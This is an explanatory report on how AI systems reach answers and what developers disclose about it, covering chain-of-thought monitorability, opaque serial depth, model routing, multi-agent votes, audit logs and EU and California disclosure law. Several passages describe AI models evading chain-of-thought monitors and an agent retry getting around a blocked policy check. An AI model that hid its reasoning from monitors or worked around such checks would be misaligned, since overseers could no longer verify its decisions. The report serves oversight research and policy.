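# Disclosing how an AI system reasons so that outsiders can judge its conclusions

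## What there is to disclose about how an AI system reaches an answer

Most AI systems that answer questions in writing are built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produces new text piece by piece. The model does part of its work as text and part as arithmetic that nobody reads. In many products, other software chooses which version of the model runs, fetches documents, or runs several copies and merges their results. A disclosure of how such a system reasons is a statement about how the model and any such software work, made by the company that developed the model or the organisation that put it to use. It is for people who must decide how far to trust an answer when they did not build the system and may have seen only the answer.

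The subject reached the general press in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid a dispute over whether the model's training had made it harder for humans to monitor (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The problem is older, and an ordinary office decision illustrates it.

### A benefits claim

Suppose a benefits agency receives a claim for unemployment support. The rules require 26 weeks of insured work in the past year. The claimant held two jobs with overlapping payslips, and the form gives an address across the border, which makes no difference under the rules. A case handler gives the file to an AI system and asks whether the claim is eligible. The system replies, "Not eligible, 24 weeks."

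In Version A, one model reads the file and answers. In Version B, five agents work on the claim, each a running instance of a model with its own instructions, and an aggregation rule combines their five views into one. If that rule is a majority vote and four of the five agents find against the claimant, the case handler sees the same sentence on the screen as in Version A.

The claim is hypothetical, but AI is already used in benefit cases. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on the EU's AI Act, gives as one example of high-risk AI a system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. In the United States, Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reported that states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had invested in AI that analyses food-assistance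 cases and flags potential problems. The Commission also treats flagging as high-risk, even though it stops short of a decision, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal.

### Inside the model

In Version A, software first cuts the claim file into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architecture, describes the next steps in Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters). The numbers pass through 22 layers, each of which recalculates them, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Nanbeige then sends the result through the same 22 layers again, so the numbers for each token go through 44 rounds of processing. Engineers call this design a looped transformer or recurrent depth; a conventional model goes through its layers only once. At the end,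 the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. This whole process is called a forward pass and produces a single token. The system repeats it for the next token, with the new token added to the input.

Between one token and the next, the model's computation consists only of numbers. An engineer with access to the model could print them all out and would not find a line reading "second employer not insured". *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes these internal computations as "not easily interpretable". This is largely a result of training. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, so its tokens keep roughly the meanings people give them. The numbers in the middle layers only have to be useful to later layers, so training does not similarly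 push them towards a form that people could follow. Researchers can work out some of what happens in these layers, but their methods require access to the model's parameters. For a closed model, only the developer can apply them, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council.

A model can also work through a problem in writing. In Raschka's example, a user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. This text is called the chain of thought. Every token in it becomes input for the forward passes that follow, so the model can use the text much as a person uses scratch paper.

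*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why this matters for oversight. In a standard model, information within a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a token. So if a chain of reasoning has more consecutive steps than the layers can hold, the model has to write some of it out as text. People can by default understand that text because the model learned from human language.

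The same paper states the limits of its argument. The argument shows that some of the reasoning on a hard problem appears in the text, but other reasoning may not. It gives no assurance on easy problems, where a model may tend to write out steps it does not need to reach the answer (Korbak and colleagues call this "propensity", as distinct from "necessity"). Counting insured weeks across two overlapping jobs probably takes a fair number of consecutive steps, while treating a claim less favourably because of a foreign address might take very few. The maximum length of the unwritten chain, which researchers measure as opaque serial depth, depends on the architecture. Some newer designs carry numbers over from one token's computation to the next, which allows far longer chains than Nanbeige's second lap.

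### Around the model

Describing Version A as "one model" is a simplification. There is often a router between the case handler's screen and the model, which decides which model or effort setting handles each request. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026 and found that such choices are ordinary practice. Amazon's Bedrock can predict how well each model in a family would respond to a prompt, then choose one based on quality and cost. Google offers a "latest" name that points to each new version when it is released. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, can switch to another model when the first is down, over its rate limit, or refuses to reply. If an agency tested its system in spring and cites the model's name at an appeal in autumn, that name may refer to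 a model that never processed the claim.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. The system may take the 26-week rule from the agency's current page if it searches the web, but otherwise the rule comes from the model's training and may be an old version. Schmalbach notes that on OpenAI's platform, the model decides whether to search once a developer has switched search on. Memory, the information a system keeps from earlier work, also brings in material from outside the file. People can inspect memory stored as text. When memory is stored in unreadable form, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set no limit on how long the hidden reasoning could be, because any amount of unread computation could have gone into what was stored.

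An answer also depends partly on chance, because the software usually picks each token with some randomness. The same file can produce "eligible" on one run and "not eligible" on the next. Some systems run a question many times and keep the most frequent answer, or the one that scores best on a check. A case handler who sees only the most frequent answer cannot tell whether it came up in 19 of 20 runs or in 11.

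Version B adds an orchestrator, the program or model that assigns work to the agents and collects their results. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a common arrangement in which a main agent hands tasks to subagents, each subagent works from its own context (the text available to it), and the main agent combines what they return. For the benefits claim, the orchestrator might give all five agents the whole question, or it might have one check the employment dates and another the residence rules. Five votes would mean different things in the two cases. The aggregation rule does not have to be a vote. When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, Elon Musk said its agents settled on the best answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority, according to the newsletter issue *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*. That description leaves open how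 the agents resolve disagreements.

All this makes Version B harder to document than older automated systems, in which the decision was a single bounded event that an organisation could log. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how, with several agents, the decision is split among them and each holds part of the context.

Outsiders see only as much of this as the system displays. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the reasoning text it returns is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and a setting can omit the summary too. For multi-agent requests, according to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, users receive the leader agent's tool calls and final response. The sub-agents' reasoning is returned only on request, in encrypted form. Such policies change. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* described Anthropic and the Chinese developer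 DeepSeek as showing the full chain of thought, and OpenAI as giving a summary. The post also pointed out that no tool existed for checking a summary against the text behind it. A disclosure therefore has to specify whether the reader is looking at raw text or a summary, because the two look much alike on a screen.

### Design facts, records and test results

Disclosures about how an AI system reaches an answer tend to mix three kinds of information. Design facts apply to every answer the system gives until someone changes the design. A record covers a single answer. Test results describe how the system behaved on a set of trial cases.

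The data protection scholars Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew part of this distinction before language models were in wide use. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), they separated explanations of how a system functions from explanations of a specific decision, and noted that the second kind is possible only after the decision. With automated credit scoring, a lender can tell an applicant in advance what types of data the system considers, but it can't tell her which of her own data counted, and with what weight, until the decision has been made. They allowed an exception for simple formulas that the lender discloses in full, since an applicant could then work out the reasons for the decision ahead of time, but a language model has no such formula to publish.

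Design facts include the number of layers, whether the model loops, whether agents can read one another's drafts, and the aggregation rule. They are useful because someone can establish them without watching the system run. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make this case for their measure of unwritten reasoning, which a developer can determine before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Design facts can also rule out some explanations. If the agents have no channel between them, for example, agent four did not copy agent two. But design facts cannot show how the system handled a particular claim, and they can stay true while what an outsider cares about gets worse. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to ignore ordinary later training, even when that training makes the chain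 of thought illegible in practice, so they recommend using it alongside direct tests.

Each individual claim needs its own record. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, a short entry listing the model version that served the request, the effort setting, any tools or fallbacks, and what the provider has redacted. Several platforms in the survey exposed some of this information, but none offered a portable record of the full route.

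A log can also be useless because of what it omits. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent called a database but omits both the query and the data that came back. In another of the paper's cases, the log shows an agent reading customer records and sending an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier email or that a human approved the rewritten one. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell a compliant run from a retry that got around the rule. The paper also proves that if a log's format lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events it contains. A log of Version B that records five votes but has no field for what each agent had read beforehand has this flaw. Even an excellent log holds only what passed through the system as text or as an event, so it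 does not include the computation between tokens, at least not in any readable form.

Test results come closest to showing whether the system is any good, but only on average. If an agency reports that its system agreed with experienced case handlers on 95 percent of old claims, the claimant may still be in the other 5 percent. Results also depend on what the testers asked the system to do. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its design, tests and risks. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the models could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, and adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade them. This is useful evidence of what the model is able to do, but it gives a claimant no reason to think that a model evaded monitoring while counting weeks.

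### The outsiders

The agency is itself an outsider to the developer, so it cannot disclose facts it never received. Moore (2026), writing in *Deeper Dive* about commercial agent platforms in healthcare, distinguishes auditing what an agent produced from understanding how the system works. He writes that customers typically cannot fully inspect the system prompts, the routing, the messages between agents, the retry policies or the exact configuration of the agents that review other agents' work.

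The case handler, as the user, has a few minutes to decide whether to accept the recommendation or check it by hand. Knowing that the vote was four to one, or that the system never looked up the current rule, would help with that decision, but a forty-page system card would not.

The claimant did not choose the system and may never see it. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people in this position can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation using a high-risk system. However, the EU has moved its obligations for high-risk systems of this type to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A claimant needs a record of their own case in plain words and enough information about the system's design to know what to challenge.

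The wider public, including journalists and researchers, can reasonably expect design facts and test results, but should not see a stranger's claim file. Auditors also need the records, in large numbers. According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Regulators have similar needs across many agencies, and they need different organisations to report the same facts in the same way. A court usually looks at a single decision long after the event. The model may be gone by then, so the court depends on a record from the time that nobody could have edited without detection, such as one with digital signatures that a third party can verify.

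### Four questions

Versions A and B both show "not eligible" on the screen, and any of these outsiders comparing them would want to find out four things.

1. Could the deciding reasoning have gone unwritten? The chain of thought in Version A counts weeks and arrives at 24. If the model was able to settle the matter within a forward pass, by reacting to the foreign address, then a reader who finds no mention of the address has learned rather little. In Version B the same doubt applies to each agent, and it grows if the agents can pass one another anything other than text. Design facts bear on this most directly, since the question is what could have happened.

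2. Which model answered? Test results for one model are poor evidence about another, and a router, a moving version name or a fallback can put another in its place without any change on the screen. In Version B the question applies five times over, and again to the orchestrator if that is a model too. Only the record of the particular answer can settle it.

3. Did the agents reach their views independently? Four votes to one sounds like four separate assessments. If agents two to five read agent one's draft before they began, or if all five run on a single model that mishandles overlapping payslips, the vote may be worth little more than one assessment. The design shows who was able to read whose work, and the log shows who did and in what order. One of the system builders interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of how early adopters think about transparency, named the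 order and the interactions between agents as what a person needs in order to see why something happened. Another complained that the agents "talk a lot", too much for anyone to keep track of.

4. Does the written record reflect the real reasons? The log may be complete, the model the right one and the agents separate, and the text may still present the week count as the reason when something else in the file tipped the answer. Reading the text more closely will not expose this, but an experiment might. The agency can run the claim again with a local address and everything else unchanged. If the system now finds the claimant eligible, the address mattered, whatever the text gave as the reason. One changed answer is weak evidence, because random sampling alone can produce it, so the comparison takes many runs of both files.

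## What laws and companies already require or disclose

Developers who sell in the European Union already have to document some of the design facts that bear on these four questions, but most of that documentation goes to regulators and business customers, and the public sees very little of it. California's law requires large developers to publish a good deal about catastrophic risk but little about how a model arrives at an answer.

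### Models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that companies build on them. The rules for models apply to "general-purpose" ones, which can handle a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the developer must keep a technical file and give it to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, on request. Companies that build the model into their own systems (the Act calls them downstream providers) receive a shorter set of information. The public gets a summary of the training content, but it need not include anything about how the model works.

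*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical file, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The developer of a looped model such as Nanbeige could hardly describe its key design choices honestly without mentioning the loop.

The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers information for downstream customers, requires the architecture and parameter count but omits the design choices included in the fuller version. This omission matters for hidden reasoning because a looped model reuses the same parameters on every pass. A developer could truthfully tell a customer "transformer, three billion parameters" whether the model runs its layers once or ten times. Neither annex defines how detailed the description of the architecture has to be.

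Both annexes mainly cover single models. The exception is an item in Annex XI for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale damage. Their developers must also describe, "where applicable", the system architecture and how its software components feed into each other. That could include a router or an orchestrator. It probably also includes a vote among five agents if the developer sells them as one product, since the vote is then part of the processing, but the wording is ambiguous.

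Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), comes with a Model Documentation Form that puts the required facts in one place. The form in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) marked each item as meant for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories agree to answer further questions from downstream providers within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. They also agree to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, which could be useful in a late appeal.

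Under this chapter, signatories have to publish only contact information for requesting the documents, though the Code encourages them to consider releasing more. For models with systemic risk, a separate safety and security chapter covers the extra items in Annex XI. Signatories with such models also write a Model Report on risks and safeguards for the AI Office.

Open-source developers are exempt from providing the technical file and the downstream information if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model carries systemic risk. The exemption is reasonable for a model like Nanbeige, since anyone can count its layers. But no one can tell from the parameters what router or orchestrator a company puts around the model when running it as a service.

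### Systems that help decide about people

The benefits agency's system falls under the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to the whole system and so cover both Version A and Version B. The vendor prepares a technical file for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this file to explain the system's general logic, its interaction with other AI systems, and "how software components build on or feed into each other". On any ordinary reading, an aggregation rule belongs in that file.

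The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the agency using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The agency must receive instructions for use that state the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it, and how to collect and read the system's logs. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", information that helps the agency interpret an output.

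There is a good argument that a case handler cannot interpret "not eligible" without knowing that five agents decided it by majority vote, and whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two. But Article 13 does not mention agents or votes, and a vendor could reply that an accuracy figure is enough. Guidance or a court ruling will have to settle the question.

The EU's public register of high-risk systems may be the claimant's best source. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires only a "basic and concise description" of the data a system uses and its operating logic. But except in law enforcement, migration and border control, vendors must also upload the instructions for use, so a claimant's lawyer can read a document written for the agency. The agency, as a public body, adds its own entry with a summary of its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

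None of this helps a claimant before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, and the delay can be longer for existing systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that buys Version B now and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years before the rules apply.

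One transparency duty, in force since 2 August 2026, requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 50. This duty does not cover our claimant, because only the case handler interacts with the system directly, and the case handler already knows it is an AI.

The amending regulation also changed who can demand explanations. Where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises that system, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The office can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it and retain documents, and its officials can question staff during an inspection. A company that sells its own model as a team of agents could therefore have to explain how the agents reach a joint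 answer, but only to the regulator. If a vendor builds Version B around another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the system instead.

To comply, that vendor needs facts from the model's developer. From December 2027, the two must sign a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service could be enough to do this.

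### California, New York and the missing standards

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law requires developers of the largest models to publish far more than the EU does. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes two main documents: a company-wide framework on how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report on a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards.

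Nothing on that list would require a developer to mention a looped architecture, a router or a vote. A developer would presumably have to address unwritten reasoning in its framework only if it judged that such reasoning added to catastrophic risk. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53*. An earlier California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data. In California, as in the EU, the public therefore has a stronger claim to information about a model's training data than about how the model works.

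New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, applies only to large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A vendor that assembles five agents around somebody else's model is outside both laws unless it also develops frontier models.

Members of Congress introduced a Foundation Model Transparency Act that drew on an academic index of company disclosures, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The bill imposes no requirements until it passes.

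Standards bodies haven't filled the gap either. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late, and in the summer of 2026 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) described many of those standards as still in development. The regulation that postponed the rules does mention "Agentic AI", in a list of codes for the organisations that will certify AI systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

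For anyone who has to write or request one of these documents, this is how they compare:

| Document | Who receives it | What it covers on reasoning design | Several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for a general-purpose model (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, parameters, design choices | Only with systemic risk, "where applicable" |
| Downstream information (Annex XII) | Companies building on the model | Architecture, parameters | Only how the model connects to outside software |
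| Technical file for a high-risk system (Annex IV) | Authorities and certifying bodies | General logic, design choices, links between components | Yes |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The organisation using the system; usually also the public, through the register | Whatever the user needs to interpret an output | Yes, but with no mention of agents |
| Register entry (Annex VIII) | The public | A short description of operating logic | Yes, briefly |
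| SB 53 framework and report | The public | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

### What companies publish

The index that Congress drew on is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. Its team scores each company on 100 one-point indicators covering how the company built its flagship model, what the model is like, and what happens once people use it. For the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

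IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

The averages are weak evidence that companies have become less open, although Wan and colleagues do describe the earlier progress as reversed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that this edition was the first to change the indicators, and that the team deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. For example, a company now earns the point for basic model properties only if it discloses everything on a list that includes the types of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture. Earlier editions spread such facts over more indicators, so a company that disclosed only some of them could lose points without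 changing what it disclosed.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Excluding them raises the 2025 average to about 49 and removes around half of the apparent fall. In 2024 every company in the index filled in its own report, often publishing new facts in the process, but in 2025 the researchers had to fill in the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Some of the decline may only reflect that fewer companies were willing to fill in a report.

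Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition are more reliable, since every company was scored on the same indicators. Four of these cover information about the model itself: its basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, any models it derives from (through distillation, for instance), and the computing power and time it needs for a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. Anthropic scored on at least one. Its other disclosures were much like OpenAI's but more numerous, and OpenAI scored where Anthropic did not on only two indicators, bug bounties and data retention.

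Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index's results fit this suggestion. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) that the index scored, all ranked in the middle.

The index covers little about systems with several agents. Its "agent protocols" indicator covers which standard ways of connecting to agents a model supports. Other indicators, such as those for system prompts, change logs and "intermediate tokens" (the chain of thought), relate indirectly to routing and visible reasoning. Under the published definitions, a company could score 100 without disclosing that its product takes a vote.

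These scores describe the flagship models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones. Many documents describe the newer models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent collection, covers 28 releases from nine developers up to September 2026. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, but outsiders still disagreed about how far anyone could monitor the model's reasoning.

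Facts about routing and agents tend to appear outside system cards. OpenAI describes its subagents in its developer documentation, and Anthropic explains in its own that the reasoning it displays is a summary. A company can rewrite these pages at any time, whereas a system card has a date and belongs to a particular release. Sometimes the relevant fact appears in a third party's notes. Under a chart of benchmark scores and prices, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", which means another model may have produced some of the answers.

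### What nobody has to supply

No rule requires developers to report a figure for how much a model can work out without writing it down. Article 53 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to set common methods of measurement, particularly for training compute and energy use. A regulator with a very detailed Annex XI file could perhaps calculate the depth of unwritten reasoning from the architecture, but a downstream company with only a parameter count could not.

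When several agents contribute to a conclusion, the most basic facts are how many there were, what each could read, and what rule combined their answers. Regulators should be able to find these facts in the technical files of high-risk systems once the duties apply. The public has no clear right to them, and hardly anyone has such a right for systems outside the high-risk categories. None of the EU documents or index indicators specifically covers whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

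The Act requires vendors to explain how their logs work, and the Code calls for keeping old documentation for years. Neither specifies anything like the route receipt that Schmalbach proposes, which would show which model handled a particular claim.

The largest gap concerns the reasoning text. Article 13 covers a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, which might well include a chain of thought. But there is no specific test for whether that text matches what produced the answer, and nobody has to publish a comparison of summarized reasoning with the original. Some researchers propose that outside auditors check these things, but developers can decline.

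## Measuring how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of reasoning it could complete without writing anything down. Developers can estimate it but don't have to report it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined the measure in March 2026. In September, Redwood Research, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a variant with a more specific rule for what counts as readable.

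### Why long reasoning has to come out as text

A transformer, the standard design for language models, does a large amount of arithmetic for each token, but it does most of it in parallel. Only a limited number of steps can each use the result of the step before.

An early layer can use a late layer's result only if that result has been written as a token, however long the text is. At the 500th token, for example, layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced for the previous 499 tokens, but not what layer 40 produced for any of them.

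Suppose a model with 60 layers is given a problem with 200 steps, each of which needs the answer to the previous one. Assume for simplicity that one layer can do one step. The model can do 60 steps before it has to write down an intermediate result, so it needs to write down at least three of them before it can answer. Wider layers wouldn't help, because extra width only lets the model do more things at the same time.

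Many problems can be solved faster by working on several parts at once. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, but a machine that can do many additions at once can add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the totals in pairs, and finish in six rounds. Most computer scientists believe that other problems can't be sped up this much, however many processors work on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of moves when chance affects the outcome of each one. A model with limited depth should struggle to do much of that kind of planning in a single forward pass.

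### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a quantity from complexity theory, to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. They chose it over the number of layers, the obvious measure, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. For instance, models rescale their numbers at several points, and it's unclear whether each rescaling counts as a layer.

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Each gate either combines two numbers or applies a function to one. The combining operation must give the same result however a long series is grouped, as adding, multiplying and taking the larger number do. The function must be made of smooth pieces. One example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the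 longest path from an input to an output.

The paper works through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step). The four units work at the same time, so the layer costs 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies the four numbers it receives by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). This layer costs 4.
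- The output unit multiplies its four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which costs 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had 1,000 units each, every sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25. The network would be 250 times as wide but less than three times as deep.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. That is, depth(f) = min over C of max over P of length(P), where C ranges over the circuits that compute the function f and P over the paths through each circuit. The circuits must also stay within a size limit (polynomial in the number of the model's parameters), because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is infeasible in practice, so researchers describe one circuit that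 computes the function and count its depth, which gives an upper bound on the true depth.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one point whose content people can read to the next. In an ordinary chatbot, the readable points are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has carried out a very long computation, but each unreadable stretch of it is only one forward pass.

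The definition doesn't specify who marks points as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find there. The other is to check whether developers trained the model to imitate human writing at that point, in which case the content there should mean roughly what it appears to mean. They concede that neither is a precise definition.

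### The figures for Gemma 3

The same paper applies the method to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The researchers did the calculation by hand (with help from another AI model, whose work they checked) and wrote a program that does it automatically.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
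| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers look back over only 512 tokens, and each takes 169 steps. The other four can look back over the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181 steps each. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end takes another 48. The total is 3,718 + 724 + 48 = 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps, because a sum over twice as many tokens needs one more round of addition.

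The program takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours, but the program's results are about 28 percent too high. It follows the model's code literally and misses shortcuts. If the code multiplies six pairs of numbers, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the program counts five steps. A person would notice that the constant can be added together with the products, which leaves four.

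Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The model had 91 billion parameters and used about 11 billion for each token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

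That comparison is weaker than it looks. The mixture has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. With 28 layers and the same number of steps per layer, Gemma would score about 6,570, so the layer count explains roughly two thirds of the gap. The researchers also assumed a text of 512 tokens for the mixture and 128,000 for Gemma, but this matters little because most of Gemma's layers use only nearby tokens. Gemma also rescales its numbers at more points than a plain transformer does, which may matter more. By the hand count, the extra rescalings add about 50 steps per layer, and the paper's specification of the mixture doesn't include any. If the mixture lacks them, they explain most of the remaining gap.

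Later figures from the same program show the opposite pattern. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, and 13,750 for a dense version with 31 billion. They attribute the higher figure to a sorting step that groups tokens by expert and then restores the original order. This step makes the model run faster without adding to its true depth, but the program can't remove it. The evidence therefore shows that a developer can build a very large model with few layers by adding experts, but not that using experts in itself lowers depth.

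### How depth grows in other designs

For a disclosure, the exact figure often matters less than how it grows. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the number of values that represent each token. The formulas come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and leave out constant factors.

| Design | How unread work carries over | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
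| Standard transformer | Only upwards through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Each token's step hands a list of numbers to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | The model's last layer feeds its numbers straight back into the first | L × latent steps × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | The system stores numbers and reads them back in later sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
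| Text diffusion | Only as drafts, if people can read them | Depth of one drafting step |

The length of the text hardly affects how much reasoning a standard transformer can do without writing it down, but it can matter more than anything else in a recurrent network. A recurrent network passes its internal state from one token to the next, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of 100,000 steps.

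Latent chains of thought allow even more unwritten reasoning. In COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its final layer back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. Each such step adds a full forward pass of computation without producing any text to read.

Text diffusion models instead start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly until it settles. If each draft counts as readable, the depth is that of a single revision, but whether the drafts should count as readable is contentious.

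The row for recurrent networks doesn't apply to every design that engineers call recurrent. Sheffield and colleagues, who developed the Redwood variant, discuss Mamba, which usually processes text one token at a time and passes along a hidden state. Its calculations can be rearranged so that most of them happen in parallel. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a similar transformer, however the software runs it.

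### Redwood's variant, NLS depth

NLS depth is named after "natural-language-rooted" nodes, Redwood's term for readable points. It still uses a longest path but changes two parts of the definition.

One change concerns the gates. Any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one counts as a single step, and the circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. The more important change is the rule for readable points, which looks at how the developer built and trained the model:

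- The model must have learned from material that people can understand to produce what appears at that point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text, and so does the output of other language models.
- Practically every token that can appear there must have got its meaning from that training, or have a plain assigned meaning such as "end of text".
- The developer must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

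Sheffield and colleagues add a condition that they think already follows from these. During training, a model learns by passing corrections backwards through its calculations, and these corrections must not pass through the readable point. Otherwise training could nudge the tokens towards whatever helps later layers, regardless of what the tokens mean to people.

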